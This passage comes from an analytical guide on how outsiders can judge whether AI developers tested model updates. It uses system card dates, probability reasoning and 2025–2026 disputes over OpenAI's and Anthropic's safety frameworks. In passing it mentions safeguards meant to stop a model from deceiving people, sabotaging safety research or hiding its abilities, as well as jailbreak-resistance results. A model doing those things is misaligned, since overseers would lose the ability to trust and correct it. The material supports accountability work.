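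An outsider who consults only the visible list of cards on the Safety Standards page can also miss recent ones. On 5 September 2026, the newest card in that list was for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, although OpenAI had published the GPT-5.6 card in July and the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September. Anyone who took the list to be complete could have concluded that OpenAI had stopped documenting its models. The newer cards were on the hub, which the page links to.

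An outsider would be sensible to save a dated copy of whatever a search finds, and of any list where it finds nothing. Then, if the developer adds an appendix the following week, the outsider can show what was public at the time of the complaint.

### Why a missing document is weaker evidence than it looks

Testing a model and publishing the results are separate duties under both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the EU's Code of Practice. A company can do all the testing that either requires for an update without leaving any public evidence of it.

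A developer may also publish only part of its assessment. In the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report. The internal report contains details that could help attackers, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used it when recommending the models' release.

How much an outsider can infer from a missing document depends on the company's publishing habits. Suppose a company tests ten updates. It publishes results for six on the day of release and two more about a month later, and it never publishes results for the last two. For updates it hasn't tested, it publishes nothing. The table shows how likely an outsider is to find no document in each case.

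| Time since release | No document, if the company tested the update | No document, if it didn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 in 10 | 10 in 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 months | 2 in 10 | 10 in 10 | 5 |

After ten days, a missing document is two and a half times as likely for an untested update as for a tested one, and after two months it is five times as likely. Neither ratio is close to proof, and waiting longer doesn't help, because this company never publishes some of its results. If it never published anything about minor updates, the ratio for those would be 1, and an outsider could learn nothing from a missing document.

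Company habits also differ by type of release. OpenAI nearly always publishes a card with a new flagship model, so a flagship without one would be a serious warning sign. It has been much less consistent about publishing cards for updates to ChatGPT's default model.

A delay matters more when California's law requires a transparency report for the update, because a late report could be a breach even if the company did all its testing on time.

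### Two gaps in spring 2025

The best-known complaints about missing cards concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and the two companies explained themselves differently.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card for it on 16 April, 22 days later. Between those dates, Google told reporters that it considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a card once the model was generally available. It published the card before general availability, which came in June. The first card was only six pages long, and critics complained that it didn't mention Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google published results for dangerous capabilities later.

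Google's explanation was a weak reason for the delay, since the public could already use the model. Critics could accurately write in early April that Google had released the model without a card, but they had no evidence to contradict the company's account that it had tested the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and told reporters that there would be no separate system card because the model wasn't a frontier model. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published the model's results on standard safety tests, such as whether it refused harmful requests. OpenAI also argued that GPT-4.1 raised different safety concerns from a frontier model because it accepted no new kinds of input and was no more intelligent than o3.

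That is a reasonable argument about which tests a weaker model needs, if its safeguards are about as good. It was less reassuring on the day of release, because OpenAI didn't publish o3's card until two days later. The explanation at least settled whether a card was coming, so outsiders could argue about whether "not a frontier model" was a good enough reason to do without one.

### The GPT-5 update of October 2025

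On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. It announced the change in its release notes. OpenAI published the safety results 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), together with a notice on its main website.

A critic who searched for a safety document on 13 October, ten days after the update, and found none could correctly have written that OpenAI had published no safety results for the new version. A claim that OpenAI had done no safety testing would have been premature, and would have looked wrong two weeks later.

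In the addendum, OpenAI compares the October version with the one from 15 August on several kinds of test:

- In 13 categories of harmful or sensitive conversation, the new version scored higher in all but one. The largest gains were in the areas the update was meant to improve. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% in difficult conversations about mental health, and from 51% to 98% in those about emotional dependence on ChatGPT.
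- It was somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.
- OpenAI also tested its responses to harmful requests that combined text and images.
- On about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, a difference small enough to be chance.

OpenAI reports no tests of biological, cybersecurity or self-improvement capabilities, which was probably consistent with its framework's trigger for incremental updates. A change in how the model talks to distressed people gives little reason to expect a significant rise in capability, and the flat score on factual questions fits with the model not having become more knowledgeable. But those questions have little to do with planning an attack, so the addendum can't rule out a gain. A critic who had asked on day ten whether OpenAI had retested dangerous capabilities would still have had no answer on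 day 24 or later.

The addendum also doesn't show whether OpenAI finished testing before release. It gives the dates of the update and the document, but not of the tests. OpenAI wrote that it had created the tests for mental health and emotional dependence with this launch, and that it ran them on the August version retrospectively. The addendum therefore shows that OpenAI had tested the October version by 27 October, but not that it ran all the tests before people started using that version on 3 October. Outsiders should keep those two claims apart, because a safety test is most useful when the result is available before release.

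### The GPT-5.6 update of August 2026

OpenAI documented its 6 August 2026 update much faster and in more detail. The update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, which had the same names. OpenAI published a card the same day, in which it distinguished the two sets by month.

The shared names could have misled outsiders. Someone searching for the model's card would find OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, and might conclude that OpenAI was relying on a month-old assessment for a changed model. Or someone who found the August card might apply its results to the Sol they were using in Codex, which was still the July version.

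How thoroughly OpenAI retested the new versions depended on the risk. In biology, it ran four tests for the High level on both updated models, and each model exceeded the indicative threshold on three. One was a virology test with a threshold of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. Another tested hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, and both models exceeded its threshold when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Neither model reached the threshold on the fourth test, which involved correcting errors in published laboratory procedures. Sol scored 44% on it, against a threshold of 54%.

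OpenAI also had three tests of biological design for checking whether the models had reached Critical, but it ran only two. The models scored below the threshold on both, and because OpenAI decides by majority, the third test couldn't have changed the outcome. The July version of Sol had already scored below the threshold on it. An outsider who noticed the missing result without reading the explanation might have suspected that OpenAI was hiding something.

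OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests on near-final checkpoints, not on the models it released. It wrote that it had added no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" between those checkpoints and the final models. That wording rules out deliberate improvements but not accidental ones, which are a large part of what OpenAI's trigger for incremental updates is supposed to catch. The risk was probably small because the checkpoints were close to final, but readers can't check how close.

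In simulated attacks on computer networks, the Sol checkpoint succeeded at least once in 10 of the 12 scenarios OpenAI ran, and the Luna checkpoint in 8 of 13. GPT-5.5 Thinking had succeeded in 12 of 13. OpenAI rated both new versions High but below Critical because their abilities were similar to those of the July versions.

OpenAI ran no tests of AI self-improvement. It explained that Sol's capabilities were similar to those of the July version "across several intelligence evaluations", and that the July version had been below High. This is a rare public example of a company using a light evaluation to decide that it didn't need a longer one. OpenAI didn't name the evaluations or give the scores. General tests can also miss a gain in a particular ability, as GPT-6 Astra's jump in cybersecurity showed a month later.

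OpenAI kept the July designations for both models, as High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement, and applied the same safeguards. It retested the August models for biology, came close to doing so for cybersecurity, and did not retest them for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore repeated only part of the assessment.

The same card includes results that OpenAI had no commercial reason to advertise. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90% of Sol's responses were acceptable, compared with 97% for the model it replaced. OpenAI noted that the decline was statistically significant but said it hadn't seen an increase in bad responses during trials with users.

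### Results hidden in a later card

OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the August versions replaced, in May and again in June. Its release notes for the June update are dated 24 June. The PDF of the August card has separate columns for the original model and both updates, with scores for harmful requests, harmful images and long conversations about mental health. In the conversations about self-harm, for example, 97% of the June version's responses were acceptable, up from 85% for the May version.

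An outsider looking for documentation of the June update could therefore find some in a card about a different model, published 43 days after the update. The scores don't show when OpenAI ran the tests, and they don't cover dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also warns that comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those it published at launch. The scores do show that OpenAI tested the June version for ordinary harms, though an outsider couldn't have learned this from the card on the day of the update.

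### Dates and retests compared

The table lists updates from three developers. "Dangerous capabilities" means capabilities in biology, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement or automated research. The last column covers only what the developer has published.

| Update | Released | First safety results found | Dangerous capabilities retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Not in the first card; results came later |
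| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | May 2025, without a system card | None in the May results |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | The same day | Yes, with automated tests |
| GPT-5 Instant, October update | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | None in the addendum |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 24 June 2026 | 6 August 2026, in another model's card | None among the scores listed for it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August update | 6 August 2026 | The same day | Biology; cybersecurity on near-final checkpoints |
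| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | The same day, in an appendix | Yes, in all three areas |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | The same day | Yes, in all three areas |

Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest example of a company testing an update when it didn't have to. Anthropic explained in the model's addendum that it wasn't "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4 under the policy at the time, so it didn't need a new assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway and published the results. If it had kept them private, outsiders would have seen a new model with no published assessment, even though the company had followed its policy.

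Specialised models can also get a full set of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences research model, has sections on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. The biology section is to be expected, since OpenAI built the model to be good at biology.

In these examples, the models with new version numbers in the second half of 2026 had documentation on the day of release, while updates that kept an old name were more likely to get it later. The GPT-5.6 update in August is an exception. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the table is biased towards updates that left a trace. Outsiders may not even know that an undocumented update happened, though they did notice the GPT-4o update of January 2025.

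The three late results with exact dates in the table were published 22, 24 and 43 days after release. An outsider who finds nothing on release day could therefore reasonably search again after about six weeks, including in the cards of any models released in the meantime. Until then, the outsider can write a dated statement such as "OpenAI has published no results for this update as of 13 October", which would have been fair on day ten and still true after the addendum came out. Asking the company takes little effort, and even a short reply may reveal whether it plans to publish a document, considers the old one sufficient, or believes that none is necessary.

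## Weighing the signals together, and how past accusations turned out

Most suspicions that an update went untested are based on several weak signals, such as a later knowledge cutoff, a better test score and a missing system card. Each has innocent explanations. Combining the signals with standard probability theory often gives a less certain answer than intuition does.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

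The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is no help at all, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. To update the odds, multiply:

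new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Suppose a company quietly updates a model called Plover. The example and its numbers are invented. About 20% of the company's updates bring a material gain in capability, so the odds of such a gain start at 1 to 4.

An outsider then finds that Plover's knowledge cutoff has moved. If 60% of updates with a material gain have a later cutoff, compared with 20% of other updates, the likelihood ratio is 3. Plover also scores higher on an independent test. If that happens with 80% of material gains and 20% of other updates, the ratio is 4. Multiplying everything gives

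1/4 × 3 × 4 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%.

This calculation treats the two signals as independent, but they probably aren't, because newer training data can include leaked test questions. Among updates with a later cutoff, a higher score might be only twice as likely when the gain is material as when it isn't. Together, the two signals would then multiply the odds by 3 × 2 = 6 instead of 12, giving odds of 1.5 and lowering the probability to 60%.

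Many other signals overlap in the same way. Better serving software can make a model both cheaper and faster, and ten news stories that repeat one launch post add no evidence beyond the post.

### Adding the missing document

The outsider also wants to know whether the company assessed Plover. Suppose it skips the assessment for 20% of its updates, so the odds again start at 1 to 4. A month passes and no document appears. If the company did no assessment, the chance of finding no document is 95%, since it might still publish a short safety note that looks like one. If it did an assessment, the chance is 30%, because it publishes some results late or never. The calculation is

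1/4 × 0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 0.79

That is a probability of about 44%.

The full accusation is that Plover became materially more capable and nobody assessed it. Both parts have to be true, so the probability is 60% × 44%, or about 27%. The accusation is therefore probably false, even though all three signals support it.

Even 27% may be too high, because companies have more reason to test an update when they expect a large gain. If this company skips the assessment for 10% of updates with a material gain and 20% of the others, the probability that the full accusation is true falls to about 15%.

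The table shows what happens to the 27% when one assumption at a time is halved or doubled.

| Assumption | Starting value | Full accusation if halved | Full accusation if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a material gain, before any evidence | 20% | 18% | 35% |
| Joint ratio for the cutoff and the score | 6 | 19% | 33% |
| Chance that the company did no assessment, before any evidence | 20% | 16% | 41% |
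| Chance of finding no document if the company did an assessment | 30% | 37% | 17% |

The starting estimate of how likely the company was to skip the assessment, made before looking at the signals, matters most, and outsiders know the least about it. They can test the model and count how often the company has published documents late, but they have almost no data on how often it skips assessments. Two people can therefore agree on every public fact about Plover and still reach very different conclusions if one trusted the company more to begin with.

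The company's publishing habits matter nearly as much, and an outsider can at least look those up. If the company published results for 95% of the flagship models it assessed, a missing document for a flagship would raise the probability that the full accusation is true to about 50%. For a minor update of a kind the company almost never documents, the probability would be 12%.

In a real case, all of these numbers would be rough guesses, so it would be more honest to give a range. The calculation also omits whether the company's rules required an assessment. More evidence about the model often doesn't settle that, as two disputes from 2026 show.

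### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, but it couldn't rule that out because the model was the first to pass the company's indicative thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests.

An outsider comparing scores might not have expected a new rating. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges. On a test of breaking into web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for the older model. OpenAI ran 34 of the web test's challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts.

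OpenAI had published the rating, so The Midas Project didn't have to infer it. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have added them before the release, so The Midas Project also alleged a breach of California's SB 53.

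Nolan reported that OpenAI answered that the safeguards weren't necessary. OpenAI said they apply only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

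The timing weakens OpenAI's explanation, because a company about to release a model has an interest in the more lenient reading of its own rule. A statement from before the model existed would be much better evidence of what the rule was supposed to mean. Still, OpenAI put its reading in the card rather than inventing it in reply to the complaint.

On these arguments, OpenAI broke its framework if the Midas Project's reading is right. It also broke it if its own reading is right but the model does have long-range autonomy. So

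P(breach) = P(Midas reading) + P(OpenAI reading) × P(autonomy)

Suppose an outsider gives each reading a 50% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has long-range autonomy. The probability of a breach is then 60%. Doubling the chance of autonomy would raise that probability to 70%. Leaving autonomy at 20% but giving the Midas Project's reading an 80% chance would raise it to 84%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why further tests of the model would not have settled the dispute.

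The evidence on autonomy was also thin. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

A court or regulator could decide which reading is right, but the office of California's Attorney General told Nolan it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one exists. Its silence therefore doesn't mean it has decided in OpenAI's favour.

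### The Claude Mythos Preview accusation

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about timing. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. That day it also published a system card and a report on the model's alignment risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argued that this was probably too late.

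The edition of the policy then in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on the day staff got the model. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a model's effect on its earlier risk analysis in two situations:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". It then has 30 days to publish.

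The post's author thought the charge about public deployment was the stronger one. On 7 April, Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it must publish a discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model, and that Mythos Preview was such a model. This suggests the company considered the April release a public deployment, although only selected organisations had access. The author saw no principled reason why the earlier release to launch partners shouldn't count too. If it did, the discussion was weeks late.

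One reader objected that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the general public can use the model, which they couldn't do in April either. On that reading, Anthropic had no duty to publish yet. The reader suggested that the passage in the card might be left over from an earlier card or a plan for a wider release. Another commenter criticised this defence, writing that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want people to hold it to them.

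The author's reading fits Anthropic's wording better. But the paragraph could plausibly have been left in a long document by mistake, and version 3.0 doesn't define public deployment, so the evidence supports a verdict of "probably late" but not a much firmer one.

The charge about the 30-day rule is weaker, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination. A determination on 24 February would have required publication by late March. But Anthropic published on time if it made the determination after about 7 March, roughly twelve days later.

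It is also unclear whether Anthropic reached that conclusion. In its alignment risk report, Anthropic (2026) judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The author couldn't tell whether "higher" amounted to "significant risks above and beyond" those of the public models. The author got an answer from Claude Opus 4.6 that there was a strong case that it did, but found the argument too confident.

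Anthropic's policy also automatically covered any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company. The author guessed that Anthropic wouldn't describe this work that way, but thought the opposite view was not crazy.

The 42-day gap may be evidence against a breach, even though it looks like evidence for one. If Anthropic had made the determination early, it would have known about the deadline, and companies usually meet deadlines they know about. Suppose there was a 30% chance of an early determination, and a 20% chance that Anthropic would then have missed the deadline. Without an early determination, it would certainly have published nothing in March. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, which puts the chance that Anthropic made an early determination and missed its deadline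 at about 8%. A sceptic could argue that Anthropic had a strong reason to miss the deadline, because publishing would have revealed an unannounced model. Raising the 20% to 40% to account for this gives about 15%.

This estimate covers only the rule as written. The author's criticism of the rule itself is harder to answer. Version 3.0 sets no deadline for Anthropic to decide whether an internal model poses the extra risk. The author proposed requiring that decision before Anthropic lets staff use the model.

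Any public reply from Anthropic to the post is hard to find, but the rule's wording has changed. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic changed the comparison from its public models to models covered by an earlier Risk Report. On 26 May it revised the rule again, describing the change only as a refinement and not mentioning the dispute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) answers one of the author's questions by making clear that "significantly" describes the size of the increase in risk. An internal model's risks must now "significantly exceed" those already analysed in public. A risk that is "very low, but higher" would be harder to call a breach under this wording. The rule still doesn't define public deployment or set a date for the decision.

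### Where past inferences held and where they failed

The table sorts these disputes and earlier cases by the step the outsider's inference was about. GPT-5.4 Pro appears three times because the forum post about it combined three claims.

| Step | Case | What outsiders inferred | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of change | GPT-4o, January 2025 | The knowledge cutoff had moved | Right; OpenAI's notes confirmed it |
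| Fact of change | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, May 2025 | Google had pointed a dated name at a newer model | Right; Google had announced it |
| Fact of change | o3, June 2025 | A price cut meant a weaker model | Very probably wrong |
| Kind of change | Claude, August and September 2025 | Anthropic had deliberately made its models worse | Wrong, by Anthropic's account; bugs in serving software were the cause |
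| Kind of change | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | A much later cutoff meant a new base model | Probably wrong |
| Kind of change | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Pro was a separate model | Very probably wrong; the authors corrected the post |
| Size of change | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Pro was more capable than the model OpenAI had documented | Right on general tests |
| Meaning of the rule | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The framework required extra safeguards | Unsettled |
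| Meaning of the rule | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic published its risk discussion too late | Unsettled |
| Existence of an assessment | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Google had published no model card | Right; a card followed 22 days after the release |
| Existence of an assessment | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | OpenAI had run no safety evaluations on Pro | Unproven |
| Existence of an assessment | OpenAI's list of system cards, September 2026 | OpenAI had removed several cards | Probably wrong; a "Load more" button had appeared |

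Outsiders did well at describing things they could see, such as a redirected name or a missing card, but worse at explaining them. In all three cases about what kind of change had been made, people noticed something real but attributed it to the wrong cause.

None of these cases ended with proof that a company had skipped an assessment its rules required. Some accusations might have looked worse with time. For example, if someone had claimed early on that OpenAI hadn't tested its October 2025 update of GPT-5, that claim would have looked worse later.

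The public facts were strongest in the disputes about what a rule meant. Both companies had published the relevant documents themselves, and the critics quoted them accurately. Such criticism can be useful even when nobody settles the dispute. When Anthropic clarified two passages of its policy in April 2026, it credited readers with noticing the unclear wording.

### Why the record is a biased sample

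The table can include only cases that somebody noticed, and outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a company. The number of rows therefore doesn't show that companies rarely skip assessments.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy gives some idea of what public signals miss. Besides finishing evaluations three days late, the company found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and choosing the best. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. These lapses are among the best-confirmed on record, and Anthropic, which confirmed them itself, judged that they posed minimal risk.

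Larger problems can also stay hidden. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The company had not considered its platforms for human feedback as a source of risk. In August it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Checking the February report's reasoning would not have revealed the gap, because the report didn't mention those platforms.

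Outsiders also can't see some models at all. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for work such as coding. Until then, outsiders had no name, price or public test score to monitor. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

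Model 2 also shows how much the choice of test can matter. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If outsiders had known only the index score, they would probably have considered the model a minor update.

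The public record is also biased because false accusations are easier to resolve than true ones. A company that did the assessment can refute an accusation by publishing the results, while one that skipped it has nothing to publish and good legal reasons to keep quiet. Suppose companies skip ten required assessments in a year. Outsiders correctly report two of these omissions and also make six false accusations. Four of the falsely accused companies publish their results, and the other four accusations stay open. The public record then shows four accusations refuted and none confirmed, although two of the eight accusations were right and outsiders missed eight of the ten omissions.

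Internal procedures do little to correct this. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company promises to investigate and to update its board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public. Its Risk Reports are more promising. They must include a review of decisions to use certain higher-risk models internally between reports, so an outsider who still wants to know when Anthropic made its decision about Mythos Preview would do best to start there.

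### Choosing words for a public claim

An accuser can avoid most false alarms by claiming only what the evidence supports. The table lists claims from weakest to strongest. In the first four rows, each claim also needs the evidence from the rows above it. An admission or an official finding can support the last two claims without that earlier evidence.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Undocumented": the company has published no safety results for this version as of a given date | A dated search of the company's cards, addenda, appendices and legal pages, with saved copies |
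| "Changed and undocumented" | A version field, a notice or a statistical test showing that the model or product changed |
| "More capable than the version the company documented" | Scores for both versions under the same conditions, with margins of error |
| "Appears to meet the company's condition for a new assessment" | The text in force on the release date, the correct baseline and an answer to the obvious exceptions |
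| "Apparently not assessed" | A statement from the company or an employee, or a missing document where the company nearly always publishes one |
| "In breach" | An admission, internal records or an official finding; or a public rule with a clear deadline that the company visibly missed |

At 27%, the accusation about Plover supports the description "more capable than the version the company documented" if the test was sound, but it doesn't support "apparently not assessed".

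The last row covers breaches that outsiders can establish on their own. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. If seven months passed without one, outsiders could tell from the dates alone that Anthropic had breached its policy, though not necessarily SB 53.

By this standard, the Midas Project could safely have written that OpenAI had released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity without safeguards the framework appears to require. That is still a serious criticism, and OpenAI would have had to answer it with the same argument about the wording. The title of the forum post about Mythos Preview, which is all many people will have seen, states as fact that Anthropic missed a required publication, but the post's summary says that the company "probably" failed on public deployment and that the 30-day charge is unclear.

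Calling something a breach also doesn't establish that it was dangerous. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds, because committing in advance is meant to prevent convenient exceptions later. An accuser can make that argument without exaggerating the risk from one update.

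### What to ask the developer first

A short list of specific questions gives the company less room for a vague answer than "Was this model tested?" does. For most updates, these are enough:

1. Did the weights behind this model name change, and on what date?
2. Did you train a new base model, repeat the post-training, or change only the scaffold or settings?
3. Which edition of your framework applied on the release date, and which earlier model did you compare this one with?
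4. Did anyone decide whether the update needed a full assessment? When, and what did they conclude?
5. Which dangerous-capability tests did you run on this exact version, and did you finish them before release?
6. Will you publish the results, and if so, when?

The fourth question matters most for rules that depend on the company's own determination. A company that answers "We considered it on 3 May and decided that the gain wasn't material" gives outsiders a date and a conclusion to compare with later documents. If nobody considered it, the company has to admit that, avoid the question or lie, and in California a lie could bring a penalty.

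Asking the company whether it did an assessment can change the odds considerably. After a month without a document, the chance that nobody had assessed Plover was 44%. Suppose a company that did an assessment would confirm it half the time and otherwise decline to answer, while a company that didn't would falsely claim to have done one 5% of the time. A clear "yes" would lower the chance to about 7%. Declining to answer would raise it only to about 60%, because half of the companies that did an assessment would also decline.

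The accuser should give the company a few working days to answer and publish its reply in full, or state that it didn't reply. If the company says it did the assessment but won't release it, "undocumented" is still accurate.
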